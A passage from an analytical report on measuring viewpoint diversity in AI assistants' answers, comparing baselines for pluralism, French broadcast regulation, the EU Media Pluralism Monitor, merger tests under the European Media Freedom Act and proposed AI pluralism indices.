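| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The two groups of researchers agree that the distance between embeddings is falling, but disagree about whether it is the right thing to measure. Qiu and colleagues make a good case that it isn't enough, but many of their rising measures have little to do with viewpoints. If two assistants both recommend capping rent increases and one starts ending its answers with an offer of further help, the measure of closing phrases rises even though their recommendations still match. Sentence matching is more relevant because it agreed best with people's judgments of meaning, so its 9.6% rise is better evidence of divergence than the fact that 14 of the 21 measures rose. The models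 compared were also fairly small, so the results may not hold for the assistants most people use.

### Why separate developers may share views

Developers make separate decisions about their models, but much of their training text comes from the same public web, which now includes pages that other models wrote. Some developers also use *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination with AI-written text might explain the similarity they found, but they did not test either explanation. Patel and colleagues say their method cannot account for the links that distillation, shared training data and common training techniques create between developers.

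Shared training methods could make models more alike even without shared data. Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. After the models had learned from example answers, the average embedding distance between them was 0.252. It fell to 0.172 after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 0.164 after a final stage. Sentence matching and word overlap also showed the models becoming more alike. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models using similar methods, so models from rival companies may differ more.

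An older experiment also suggests that training on human feedback narrows what models contribute. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 people wrote 300 short opinion essays, some alone and some with suggestions from a model. Another model summarised each essay as a list of key points, and an algorithm grouped points with similar wording. At one setting of the algorithm, distinct points made up 79% of the total when people wrote alone, 78% with GPT-3 and 74% with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only the drop with InstructGPT was statistically significant. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment tested arguments, which are closer to public debate than metaphors are.

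If raters everywhere like a moderate-sounding compromise, ten companies that train their models on such ratings could all end up with models that recommend capping rent increases during a tenancy, without copying one another. Having separate developers is a better sign of separate views when the developers work under different circumstances. For example, Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political content, so their models can be expected to differ from American ones on some questions.

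### A test on contested questions

None of these studies of AI models measured how often models from different developers take the same position on contested political or moral questions. Embedding similarity is not enough to show such agreement, because it can be high even for answers that contradict each other.

A direct test would start with several dozen questions on which surveys have recorded the public's positions. Researchers would put each question to each model 100 times, in several neutral wordings. Raters who did not know which model had written each answer would record the position the answer recommended. They would put answers that recommend no position in a separate category and record which positions those answers describe. Otherwise, two models that recommend no position would count as agreeing, even if one described five positions and the other only two.

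Three invented models show how to analyse the results.

| Recommendation | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap increases during a tenancy | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Subsidise poorer tenants | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Cap all rents | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave the market alone | 0% | 10% | 70% |

The probability that an answer from X and an answer from Y recommend the same thing is the sum of the products of their shares:

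0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48

Two answers from X give the same recommendation 54% of the time and two from Y do so 46% of the time, an average of 50%. Someone who asks X and then Y is almost as likely to get the same recommendation twice as someone who asks one of them twice. X and Z agree only 11% of the time.

In the same data, the variety that a second developer adds depends on which developer it is. The effective number of viewpoints, at order 2, is 1.85 for X alone. Pooling X equally with Y raises it to 2.04, and pooling X with Z raises it to 3.08.

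These figures also need a human comparison, which the research on metaphors lacked. In the hypothetical city survey where 55% of people wanted to cap increases, two residents chosen at random would agree 36% of the time. X and Y agree more often than that, while X and Z agree much less often.

To find out whether ownership matters, researchers should compare how often pairs of assistants agree when they run on the same model, on different models from one developer, and on models from different developers. They should also record whether one developer used another's answers in training, where that is known. If models from different developers agree as often as models from the same developer, adding developers will do little to widen the range of recommendations. If they agree less often, the size of the difference shows how much variety is associated with separate ownership, though differences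 in training data or national law might still explain it.

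## How much variety an answer should have

Any finding that an assistant's answers are too narrow depends on a *baseline*, the distribution of viewpoints that the answers should match. Models X and Y looked too alike because they agreed more often than two residents of the city would. A housing economist who thinks answers on rent control should follow the evidence rather than residents' opinions would reject that baseline.

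### Four baselines

*Open diversity* means equal space for every view, while *reflective diversity* means space in proportion to the number of people who hold each view. The media scholars Jan van Cuilenburg and Richard van der Wurff used both standards to assess news and television. In *Competition, Concentration and Diversity in European Television Markets*, Van der Wurff (2005) found something close to reflective diversity in eight countries, where moderate competition contributed to a varied supply of programmes that matched audience demand.

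Supporters of either open or reflective diversity can claim to be fair, because open diversity treats opinions equally and reflective diversity treats people equally. Karppinen, in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, warns that reflective diversity tends to reinforce the existing balance of power, because a group with little support gets little space to win more support. *Responsive diversity* (2020) calls the reflective standard obsolete and argues that journalists should represent all opinions equally while putting them into perspective.

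But open diversity depends heavily on how a researcher divides views into categories. If the researcher counts the inflation cap and the 3% cap as separate views rather than as one, they get 33% of the space together instead of 20%. Under reflective diversity, their combined share stays the same.

A baseline can also give each view space in proportion to the evidence for it, or to its support among experts. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* takes a related approach by counting variety only among valid answers. It draws on the idea from philosophy of science that inquiry is more robust when people pursue several valid explanations.

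Finally, researchers can use an earlier source of information as a baseline, such as the web search results that Wright and colleagues compared with models' claims. This comparison shows whether people who switch to an assistant see less variety than before, but the search results may already have been too narrow.

The table applies all four baselines to the model that recommended capping increases in 70 of 100 answers. The public opinion figures come from the invented city survey, and the expert and search figures are invented too.

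| Viewpoint | Model's answers | Equal space | Public opinion | Expert opinion | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap increases during a tenancy | 70% | 20% | 55% | 0% | 40% |
| Subsidise poorer tenants | 20% | 20% | 15% | 80% | 10% |
| Leave the market alone | 0% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Cap all rents | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Build public housing | 0% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Effective number (order 2) | 1.85 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.47 | 3.64 |
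| Answers that would have to change | – | 50 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

By effective number, the model's answers are too narrow compared with three of the baselines and too varied compared with expert opinion. The extra variety doesn't bring them closer to expert opinion, because 80 of the 100 answers recommend policies that none of the experts support. The bottom row shows how many answers would have to recommend something else for the split to match each baseline. Overall, the answers reflect public opinion fairly well but expert opinion very poorly.

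### Balance inside a French channel

French regulators have faced the same choice for single channels. The law of 30 September 1986 requires channels to provide fair, pluralistic and independent information, and the regulator Arcom enforces it, partly by counting the minutes of airtime politicians get. In ordinary times, the president and government get a third of political airtime, and the parties share the rest according to their election results, poll ratings and similar signs of support. During the official presidential campaign, all candidates get equal time. French rules therefore use something like the reflective baseline most of the time and the open one just before a presidential vote.

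Counting politicians' airtime misses most of what people say on a channel that specialises in debate. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, complained that the debates on CNews had too little diversity of opinion. Many people see CNews as a French equivalent of Fox News, according to Digital TV Europe's *France’s Conseil d’État orders ARCOM to re-examine case against CNews* (2024). Arcom declined to act because it believed the law required it to consider only politicians' airtime.

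On 13 February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Arcom must consider everyone who takes part in a programme, including presenters, commentators and guests. It gave Arcom six months to reconsider the complaint about CNews, without deciding whether the channel had broken the rules. Until then, a channel could have given every party its correct number of minutes while all its commentators argued for one side. Similarly, an assistant can list each party's policy and then recommend one in its own words.

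In July 2024, Arcom adopted a new test of whether a channel shows a "clear and lasting imbalance" between currents of opinion, taking all speakers into account. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Arcom also planned to use the court's ruling as the basis for the pluralism terms of new channel licences, which can last ten years.

Critics thought the court had gone too far. Revue Politique described the ruling as a blow to free expression from a judge who ought to protect it. Electron Libre's *Conseil d’Etat, a zany decision that violates the Media Freedom Act* argued that the ruling was neither justified nor proportionate. The European Media Freedom Act, then nearing adoption, would require measures that affect editorial independence to be both. The court had, however, told Arcom to respect the channels' editorial freedom. Brogi and Albanesi also cite a 2022 Moldovan case about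 balance in news programmes. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights took into account that the regulator had increased its sanctions gradually and that the channel could still publish online.

Four organisations then asked Arcom to require nine television channels and five radio stations to give each current of opinion speaking time in proportion to its weight in French society. Arcom refused, and in July 2025 the Conseil d'État upheld the refusal. The court's summary, *Pluralism in television and radio*, explains that Arcom must assess a channel's overall diversity over a long enough period, without classifying any participant by opinion.

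The 2025 ruling removes the most intrusive form of supervision, in which officials would label each guest's politics. But Arcom probably still has to decide, at least roughly, which current of opinion each speaker's remarks belong to before it can find an imbalance, and a channel can't easily predict what Arcom will find. An audit of assistants avoids part of this problem because it classifies the positions in answers and doesn't have to attribute beliefs to any person.

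### Scoring the distance from a baseline

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) develops scores for news recommenders, the software that picks articles for each reader. It starts with four models of democracy described by the legal scholar Natali Helberger, which imply different spreads of political views.

| Model of democracy | What recommendations should do | Spread of views |
|---|---|---|
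| Liberal | Support personal development and autonomy | None specified |
| Participatory | Help people act as citizens | Reflective |
| Deliberative | Present different views equally and neutrally | Equal |
| Critical | Challenge the status quo | Inverse, so rare views get the most space |

The media organisation chooses a model, and RADio measures how far the recommendations are from a comparison distribution. If the baseline shares are pᵢ, the recommendations' shares are qᵢ, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the distance is

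d = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ))

This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The rent answers are 0.33 from public opinion, 0.44 from web search, 0.56 from equal space and 0.80 from expert opinion. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose this distance partly because it always falls between 0 and 1 and is the same whichever distribution comes first. The proportion of answers that would have to change also has these properties and is easier to explain to a regulator.

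Published scores of this kind are easy to misread. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of tools for comparing simulated survey answers with real ones, leaves out the square root, which would change the distance from public opinion from 0.33 to 0.11 for the same answers.

A high score isn't necessarily bad. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that RADio's scores are not inherently good or bad, and *D-RDW* (2025) aimed for high ones. D-RDW, a news recommender, drew on a pool of articles that mentioned some parties much more than others, so the researchers wanted recommendations that did not resemble the pool. However, distance alone can't show whether a recommender has corrected such an imbalance. Suppose 70% of the articles in a pool mention party A and 30% mention party B. Recommendations split 50/50 are 0.17 from the pool and recommendations split 90/10 are 0.22 from it, so the recommender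 that made the imbalance worse gets the higher score. D-RDW also steered its selection towards a target distribution, which specifies how the recommendations should differ from the pool. Auditors of assistants should likewise measure the distance to the distribution they want rather than the distance from one they dislike.

RADio can also give more weight to items near the top of a list, because readers often stop before the end. It weights the first item at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on. If an answer covers all five views on rent control in paragraphs of equal length, the first view gets 44% of the weight and the last gets 9%, which raises the answer's distance from equal space from 0 to 0.25. Whether this steep a discount suits assistants depends on how much of an answer people read, but some allowance for order seems reasonable.

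Like coverage, the distance depends on how many answers the researcher combines. Suppose a model recommends one policy per answer, and its recommendations over 100 answers match public opinion exactly. The distance for the combined answers is 0, but the distance for a single answer that recommends capping increases is 0.52.

RADio's formula also treats two left-wing parties as being as different from each other as either is from the far right, a problem that similarity-based measures try to solve. Its other weaknesses come mostly from its data. The published test used mentions of politicians and parties as a proxy for viewpoints. Another score, meant to detect minority voices, counted people as a minority if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page, so it would include an unknown landlord but miss a famous campaigner from an ethnic minority.

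*Recommenders with a mission* (2020), which led to RADio, asked how much diversity is "enough". RADio does not answer this, because Vrijenhoek and colleagues intended their scores as tools for developers, not thresholds.

### When the facts are settled

Suppose 15% of a country's people believe that the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have tested this claim and found no support for it. Open diversity would give the claim half of the space in an answer, and reflective diversity would give it 15%, but an answer based on the evidence should give it no support. Giving it equal space would be *false balance*, which means presenting a claim with little or no evidence as a serious rival to a well-supported one. Karppinen quotes the media scholar Denis McQuail's warning that diversity can increase "without any more of what we really value".

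OvertonBench's definition of a reasonable view does not rule out false balance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". A false belief could therefore qualify because it is popular. OvertonBench largely avoids this problem because its questions are about values, but anyone applying the definition to medical questions would have to drop the second condition.

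An answer can mention a false belief without endorsing it. Telling a worried parent that some people suspect a link, and explaining why researchers rejected it, is more useful than not mentioning it. Raters should therefore record the views an answer endorses separately from those it only describes, and apply the evidence baseline to the endorsed views.

Many disputes mix facts with values. Whether rent caps reduce building is a factual question, even if economists disagree about some details, but how to weigh current tenants' security against the needs of people still looking for a home depends on values. A single baseline for the whole answer will get one of these parts wrong, so it is better to score them separately.

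### Variety among good answers

Measures that ignore quality can also give misleading results about the effects of training. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared open models at different stages of post-training. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. The researchers counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and produced output, and two programs as equivalent if they gave the same output on every test. They also tested story writing, using a language model to judge quality and similarity.

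Models trained on people's preferences were often less varied than earlier versions by measures that ignore quality, but they were more varied when the researchers counted only good outputs. Suppose one model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and another writes 24 valid programs, 12 of them distinct. The second model repeats itself more but produces more distinct valid programs.

The measure for code is flawed because it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program 16 times and 16 programs that crashed would score 0.52, while one that wrote the same valid program 32 times would score 0. The measure for stories does not have this flaw and gave a result in the same direction, so the main finding probably holds.

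Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models produced more variety overall than models trained only on example answers, but this may not apply to viewpoints in current assistants. The advantage came from writing more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models generally produced more duplicates. Assistants now rarely write incoherent answers about rent control, so they can't gain much variety by writing more coherent ones. The higher rate of duplicates is therefore the more relevant result for them.

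### Disputes about values

Evidence can't settle whether the death penalty is just, so the main standards to consider are open and reflective diversity. These two standards can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the results from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's answer on the death penalty covered four of nine viewpoints and GPT-4.1's covered three, so DeepSeek R1 did better on open diversity, which counts every view equally. GPT-4.1 did better on reflective diversity, because 41% of participants held the views it covered, compared with 7% for DeepSeek R1.

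Neither equal nor strictly proportional space works well on its own. On gay conversion therapy, equal space would give about 85% of the answer to viewpoints held by only one person each. With proportional space, a view that 5% of people hold would get about 15 words in a 300-word answer, too few to explain it. A sensible compromise would set a minimum level of support for including a view and a minimum amount of space for each view included. Both minimums would be political choices, but people could see and debate them.

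The right range of views also depends on whose opinions count. Suppose in a second country 40% of people want more public housing, 30% would cap all rents, 15% would subsidise poorer tenants, 10% would leave the market alone and 5% would cap increases during a tenancy. To match opinion in the original city, 20 of the model's 100 answers had to change. To match opinion in this country, 70 would have to change.

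Pooling the world's opinions does not solve this, because large countries dominate the total. If 300 million people hold views like those in the city and 5 million live in the second country, public housing gets 5.6% of the combined total, even though it is the second country's most popular policy. The user's own country is usually a better baseline for a question about local policy, but not where people can't speak freely. Surveys there will understate the views that people are punished for expressing, and an assistant that matched the results would underrepresent those views too.

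### Neutral answers and broad answers

Developers often aim for political neutrality, but a neutral answer can be narrow. If an assistant always recommends a moderate compromise on rent control, neither side may think it biased, even though it leaves out most of the debate. An answer that covers the whole debate may include a view that readers find offensive.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for such a trade-off by checking their coverage scores against results from Model Slant, a separate project in which people compared answers for political bias. They report a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage across seven models, so the models people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The published scores confirm this figure.

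The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, though. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The correlation also depends on one model, o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the most slanted answers. Without o4-mini, it is close to zero (about +0.08).

The comparison does show that measuring neutrality is no substitute for measuring coverage. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar slant scores (−0.068 and −0.062, where 0 is neutral), but their coverage scores on the political questions were 0.31 and 0.23. So a developer that reports only reduced bias has not shown that its model represents more people.

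### Whether a baseline can be neutral

Karppinen argues that pluralism is an *essentially contested concept*, meaning that people keep disputing its definition because they disagree about values, and more data can't settle that. On this view, no measure of pluralism is neutral, and anyone who builds an index has taken a side in the dispute. If a regulator announces that a model is 0.56 away from adequate diversity, the number looks like a technical finding, but it depends on the regulator's decision that every listed view deserves equal space.

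The problem gets worse when officials start to rely on the index. Karppinen (2017), in *Media Diversity and the Politics of Criteria*, examines how definitions become normal in policy and expert debate. He argues that research that treats diversity as measurable has shifted attention from political questions to narrower technocratic and market-driven ones, and that this shift is itself political. His later *Problem Definitions in European Policy Debates on Media Pluralism and Online Platforms* (2023) similarly examines how European policymakers decide which problems their proposals should solve.

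Declaring a baseline opens the political choice behind it to challenge. If a regulator publishes the model's 100 answers, the list of views and the reason for giving each view equal space, a critic who prefers to weight views by public opinion can repeat the calculation and report that only 20 answers would have to change under that baseline. Without measurement, developers would still decide which views deserve space when they train their models, but outsiders would have less information with which to challenge them.

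This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A developer that chooses its own baseline can pick the most flattering one, so auditors should choose the baseline before they see the results, and preferably publish scores for several. Disputing a score also takes data and expertise, which the groups an index overlooks are least likely to have. Karppinen's main concern is how power to communicate is distributed in society, which a distance between two sets of percentages does not measure.

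Some comparisons between models come out the same whichever baseline is right. If a model recommended capping increases in all 100 answers, 80 would have to change to match equal space, 45 to match public opinion, 100 to match the experts and 60 to match web search. The model with the 70/20/10 split would need fewer changes in every case. People who disagree about which baseline is right could still agree that the model with only one recommendation does worse, provided they accept the list of five views.

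## Composite risk scores for media and AI

The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Media Pluralism Monitor* rates the risk to media pluralism in a country by combining about 200 answers about its laws, media companies and newsrooms into one percentage. This method requires no list of viewpoints and no baseline. The European Commission cites the results in its annual report on the rule of law, and researchers have begun to build similar scores for AI. A composite score is easy to publish and compare, but a good result on one question can offset a bad result on another, so a loss of viewpoints may not show in the total.

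### From 200 answers to one percentage

Valcke, Picard and colleagues designed the original monitor for the European Commission. *The European Media Pluralism Monitor* (2010) presented it as a first step towards regulating media markets according to risk. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) at the European University Institute in Florence now runs the monitor, which divides pluralism into four areas with five indicators each.

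| Area | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Fundamental Protection | Free expression, disinformation, access to information, journalists' working conditions and safety, independent regulators |
| Market Plurality | Transparency of ownership, concentration of media companies, concentration in digital markets, media finances, commercial influence |
| Political Independence | Political control of media, editorial autonomy, election coverage, state funding, public broadcasters |
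| Social Inclusiveness | Access to media, minorities, local media, gender equality, media literacy |

*Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (Blagojev, Bleyer-Simon et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses 50 questions for each area. Some are legal, such as whether the constitution or the courts recognise freedom of expression, and others concern whether the authorities respect that freedom in practice. Economic questions require figures, such as the combined market share of the four largest television owners. Independent researchers in each country answer the questions using laws, official statistics, company reports and interviews.

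Each answer becomes a number from 0 (low risk) to 1 (high risk). Yes-or-no questions score 0 or 1, and questions with three possible answers score 0, 0.5 or 1. For market shares and other figures, the CMPF sets thresholds between low, medium and high risk. Missing figures can also count as a risk. If a country has neither audience nor revenue figures for a media sector, the CMPF treats the gap as a very high risk, because a government can't correct market concentration without data on it.

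The CMPF then groups the questions into sub-indicators. Within each one, it averages the scores for each type of question (legal, economic or socio-political) and weights each average by the square root of the number of questions of that type. If four legal questions all score 0 and one economic question scores 1, the weights are 2 and 1, so the risk is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. The risk would be 20% if every question counted equally, and 50% if both types did.

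The remaining steps are mostly simple averages, which combine sub-indicators into indicators, indicators into areas, and areas into a score for the whole country. The CMPF keeps indicator scores between 3% and 97% to avoid suggesting that a risk is entirely absent or certain. Serbia's five market indicators for 2026 were 60%, 64%, 97%, 67% and 82%, according to *MPM 2026*, a summary by the Serbian media association ANEM. Their average, 74%, is Serbia's score for Market Plurality.

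### What a score of 26% means

Sweden had the lowest risk to media pluralism in the European Union in 2026, at 26%, and Germany had the second lowest, at 30%. The EU average was 49%, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a news agency report. The table gives the area scores from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Sweden 2026* (2026) and its companion pages, *Germany 2026* and *France 2026*.

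| Area | Sweden | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Protection | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| Market Plurality | 55% | 49% | 71% |
| Political Independence | 22% | 17% | 39% |
| Social Inclusiveness | 16% | 30% | 34% |
| Overall | 26% | 30% | 46% |

Sweden's score of 26% is an average of coded answers, where 0 is the safest possible answer and 100 is the riskiest. It is not the probability that pluralism will fail there, or the share of viewpoints missing from Swedish news. Few of the questions concern viewpoints directly. The 2025 edition had three about how fairly public broadcasters represent political actors and views outside election periods, and some others about bias during campaigns.

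The CMPF also sorts scores into six bands, from very low risk (up to 16%) to very high risk (84% or more). It prefers bands for comparisons over time because the questions keep changing. But bands are misleading near their edges. Portugal, at 49%, is in the medium-low band, while Italy, at 51%, is in the medium-high band. Bands are also easy to misreport. Lusa, for example, described the risk in Sweden and Germany as "very low", but both countries are in the low band.

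Roberta Carlini and Maria Luisa Stasi, writing for the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, report that the two concentration indicators were among the highest risks in the 2026 results, both in the very high band. One covers media companies and the other covers digital intermediaries such as search engines and social media. But each indicator makes up only a twentieth of a country's overall score, so a rise from 3% to 97% on one of them adds less than five points to that score.

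### How a good law can hide a concentrated market

Suppose a country has an excellent law on media mergers, but the four largest owners in every sector control almost the whole market. The indicator for media companies has six parts. Four cover concentration in television, radio, newspapers and online media. The CMPF weights these by how much people use each medium, and their weights add up to 4. The other two parts, concentration across all media and the quality of the law, have a weight of 1 each. In this country, the five concentration parts score 100% risk and the law scores 0%. The country's 19 other indicators all score 15%.

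| Level | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of media companies | (5 × 100 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 | 83% |
| Market Plurality | (83 + 4 × 15) ÷ 5 | 29% |
| Overall | (29 + 3 × 15) ÷ 4 | 19% |

This country's overall risk score is lower than Sweden's. The law lowers the first figure by 17 points even though it has not prevented any concentration, and averaging with better results elsewhere hides most of the remaining risk.

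Sweden is a milder case, with a market score more than twice its overall score and no clear criteria for preventing high concentration of ownership. The Reuters Institute notes that the Bonnier group owns 40 local newspapers and national titles including *Dagens Nyheter* and *Expressen*, although state subsidies partly offset the concentration.

### Weights, judgment and borders

Weighting the four areas equally is a choice that affects countries' scores. Brogi and Parcu (2018) averaged the areas to propose a new ranking of countries in *A comparison of a new index based on the Media Pluralism Monitor*. If Market Plurality counted for half of the total and the other areas for a sixth each, Sweden and Germany would tie at 36% and France would rise to 54%. The FCC's index was similarly sensitive to its weights. The CMPF has partly answered this objection by weighting media sectors by use. In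 2025 it also put more emphasis on written analysis than on comparing scores, though news reports still lead with the ranking.

Many answers also depend on experts' judgment. Blagojev and colleagues reply that some questions have no quantitative measure and that several checks limit individual bias. CMPF staff compare answers across countries and years, a national panel reviews the most sensitive ones, and in selected countries an outside scholar reviews the full set. These checks should catch large errors, but they don't produce a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether a four-point gap between Sweden and Germany reflects a real difference in risk.

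Another difficulty is that governments don't always follow their own laws. In the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, every country assessed formally guaranteed the independence of its media regulator, but only Finland also ensured it in practice. To address this, the Media Pluralism Monitor includes questions about practice as well as law, and the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (2025), which runs it, has warned that laws are insufficient without enforcement. But if a question about a law scores 0 and one about its enforcement scores 1, the average risk is 50%, even though an unenforced law protects nobody. Taking the higher of the two scores would give 100%.

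The monitor also assesses each country separately, although media owners increasingly operate across borders. Carlini and Stasi acknowledge that the EU still needs a better way to measure risks to its public debate as a whole. AI makes this more urgent, because a single model update can change the answers people receive in every country at once.

### A legal test that few countries have

Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act requires each EU country to have rules for assessing whether a media merger could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. This *media plurality test* is separate from the usual competition review, which mainly covers prices and market power. The test must also cover the merger's effect on public opinion and account for the online environment.

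Article 22 has applied since 8 August 2025, but countries have been slow to act on it. Carlini and Stasi report that in 2025 only four countries had separate rules for assessing media mergers, and not all of those rules fully matched the article. Sixteen used economic criteria alone, and the rest had special procedures only for the audiovisual sector. Countries that have since passed new laws mostly copied the article's wording without explaining how to carry out the test. The European Commission has not issued the guidelines meant to help.

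The European Board for Media Services, which brings together national regulators, has therefore had to improvise. In April 2026 it adopted its first opinion, on the sale of the publisher Ringier's Hungarian business to Indamedia, a group many consider close to the government of the time. The Board looked at market shares, audiences and people's habits, and concluded that the sale endangered pluralism. It justified stepping in partly on the grounds that no Hungarian authority had assessed the sale's effects on pluralism.

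The Belgian publisher Rossel wanted to buy its rival IPM, a deal that would give it sole or joint control of every French-language printed daily in the country. Belgium had no suitable procedure either, and its French-language media regulator referred the case to the board. The board expressed concern about a near-monopoly but declined to give a formal opinion because it considered the case "essentially national in nature". The competition authority then approved the merger with light conditions.

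The monitor's scores could not have settled either case, because they cover a whole country and a regulator has to decide about one merger. They can also miss a merger's effect, because the monitor measures concentration by the combined share of the four largest owners. Suppose five newspaper owners have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the market. If the largest buys the second largest, the top four's share rises only from 95% to 100%, while the HHI rises by 2,400 points.

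The HHI would reflect that merger, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether to allow the deal. A regulator might have to choose between a merger and the closure of a struggling newspaper, and Carlini and Stasi want the missing guidelines to explain how to weigh pluralism against economic survival. Even similar criteria can lead to different results as circumstances change. KEK's audience-share test had once stood in the way of a sale of ProSiebenSat.1. When the Italian group MFE took over the broadcaster, KEK also applied the Article 22 criteria and found the takeover harmless because ProSiebenSat.1's market position stayed much the same.

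A merger test would also miss an AI assistant that became a major source of news by attracting users, without buying any media company.

### Scoring what developers do

One test of a score for AI pluralism is whether it could improve while assistants' answers grew narrower. The Media Pluralism Monitor could also fail this test. Since 2025 it has assessed whether AI companies in a country have agreements to pay publishers for their content. A deal with the largest publisher could lower the country's measured risk, even if the company's assistant then cited that publisher more and its rivals less.

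*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani) proposes an AI Pluralism Index that rates companies and other organisations that develop AI. It defines pluralism as the degree to which the people affected by an AI system can influence its goals, data, safeguards and use. The index uses public documents and outside evaluations to score developers on four equally weighted pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. A public consultation earns credit only if the developer publishes what it did with the responses, and a press release without details earns none.

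In a pilot, OpenAI had the highest score, 0.32 out of 1, and Anthropic came second with 0.20. The researchers found evidence for about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI, 28% for Anthropic and 18% for the median developer, and the scores leave out the rest. If coverage was similar across the pillars, OpenAI would score about 0.13 if the unknown indicators were counted as 0 and about 0.73 if they were counted as 1. Anthropic would score between 0.06 and 0.78. Because these ranges overlap, the pilot does not establish which company is more pluralistic.

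Leaving out unknown indicators also rewards secrecy. Suppose a developer has ten known indicators, of which four score 1 and six score 0, for an average of 0.40. If it withdraws the documents behind three of the zeros, those indicators become unknown and its average rises to 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. Mushkani recommends that buyers of AI systems use the version of the score that counts unknowns as 0, with a minimum score for each pillar.

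The index could easily rise while answers narrowed, because it does not measure the range of views in them. A developer might hold a consultation in which most participants ask for moderate answers, publish a careful response, and train its model to recommend capping rent increases every time. The developer would earn credit for participation and transparency. The index is better suited to measuring whether people outside the company had any say in that decision.

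### Coding the sources in answers

The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC) examines AI assistants' answers directly. It announced the project as the *AI Pluralism Monitor* (2026) and later renamed it the *AI Information Map*. Researchers ask assistants about a country's news and public affairs in English and the main local language, then record which sources each answer uses, recommends or warns against. The first phase covers ten countries, and by August 2026 MJRC had published results for Romania, Spain and Hungary.

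For Hungary, MJRC asked the free versions of ten assistants 20 questions. It rephrased each question about 8,000 times and archived around 320,000 answers. The published percentages come from a much smaller coded sample, which contains 4,435 uses of sources and includes 40 ChatGPT runs.

Citations pooled across assistants were not concentrated in a few sources. EU institutions, counted as one source, had 4.7% of citations, followed by Reuters with 3.7% and Wikipedia with 2.7%. The published shares imply an HHI between about 70 and 130. For ChatGPT alone, EU institutions had 16.2% and Reuters 14.5%, which implies an HHI of at least 550. ChatGPT cited about 13 sources per answer but only 138 different sources in its whole sample, compared with 518 for Mistral's assistant. A national score that pooled all ten assistants would hide ChatGPT's narrower sourcing.

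Language had a larger effect on which journalists' work people saw. Hungarian-language newsrooms received 20.3% of citations for questions in Hungarian and 3.7% for questions in English. An HHI would barely reflect this difference, because the English answers also drew on hundreds of sources.

MJRC found a similar pattern in Romania. The three most-used sources had about 11% of all citations, with 14% of those in English and 11% of those in Romanian. Some results for individual assistants rest on very little data. For example, each of ChatGPT's six leading sources had 7.1% of its Romanian citations, which is what one citation out of 14 would give. MJRC also found that only 17% of warnings about disinformation came with a link that readers could check, so an assistant can steer people away from an outlet without showing them any reason.

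The map would detect an assistant that began to rely on fewer sources, but the Hungarian study did not assess whether answers were balanced or complete. Varied sources do not guarantee varied views, so an assistant's figures could improve while its recommendations narrowed. MJRC also plans an indicator of whether assistants rely too much on dominant, foreign or politically controlled sources. This would help to show whose journalism is missing, but it would not count how many different positions assistants present.

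### Mapping the companies and systems behind the answers

Dragomir's Pluralism and Information Control Framework is broader than either of these projects. It would add information about AI to the existing data on media ownership, funding and audiences. Dragomir divides AI into five layers. Training data, interfaces and alignment affect pluralism directly. Alignment here means the training and rules that shape what a model emphasises, refuses or treats as authoritative. The other two layers, computing power and models, determine the conditions under which those three operate.

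Dragomir also sorts the information by how easily outsiders can get it.

| Tier | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1, observable now | Interfaces, citations, which publishers have licences or block crawlers, visits to publishers |
| 2, partly observable | Ownership, partnerships, dependence on other companies' models and computers, public contracts |
| 3, hard to observe | Full training data, internal alignment work, confidential contracts |

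Regulators would start with the first tier. They would regularly ask the main assistants a standard set of questions and note whether each answer cites local media, public broadcasters or government sources, and whether it contains errors or misleading omissions. They would also run a confidential yearly survey of publishers about licences, crawlers and visits from AI services. Dragomir has drawn up plans for seven countries but has not collected the data, so nobody knows yet how well the framework works.

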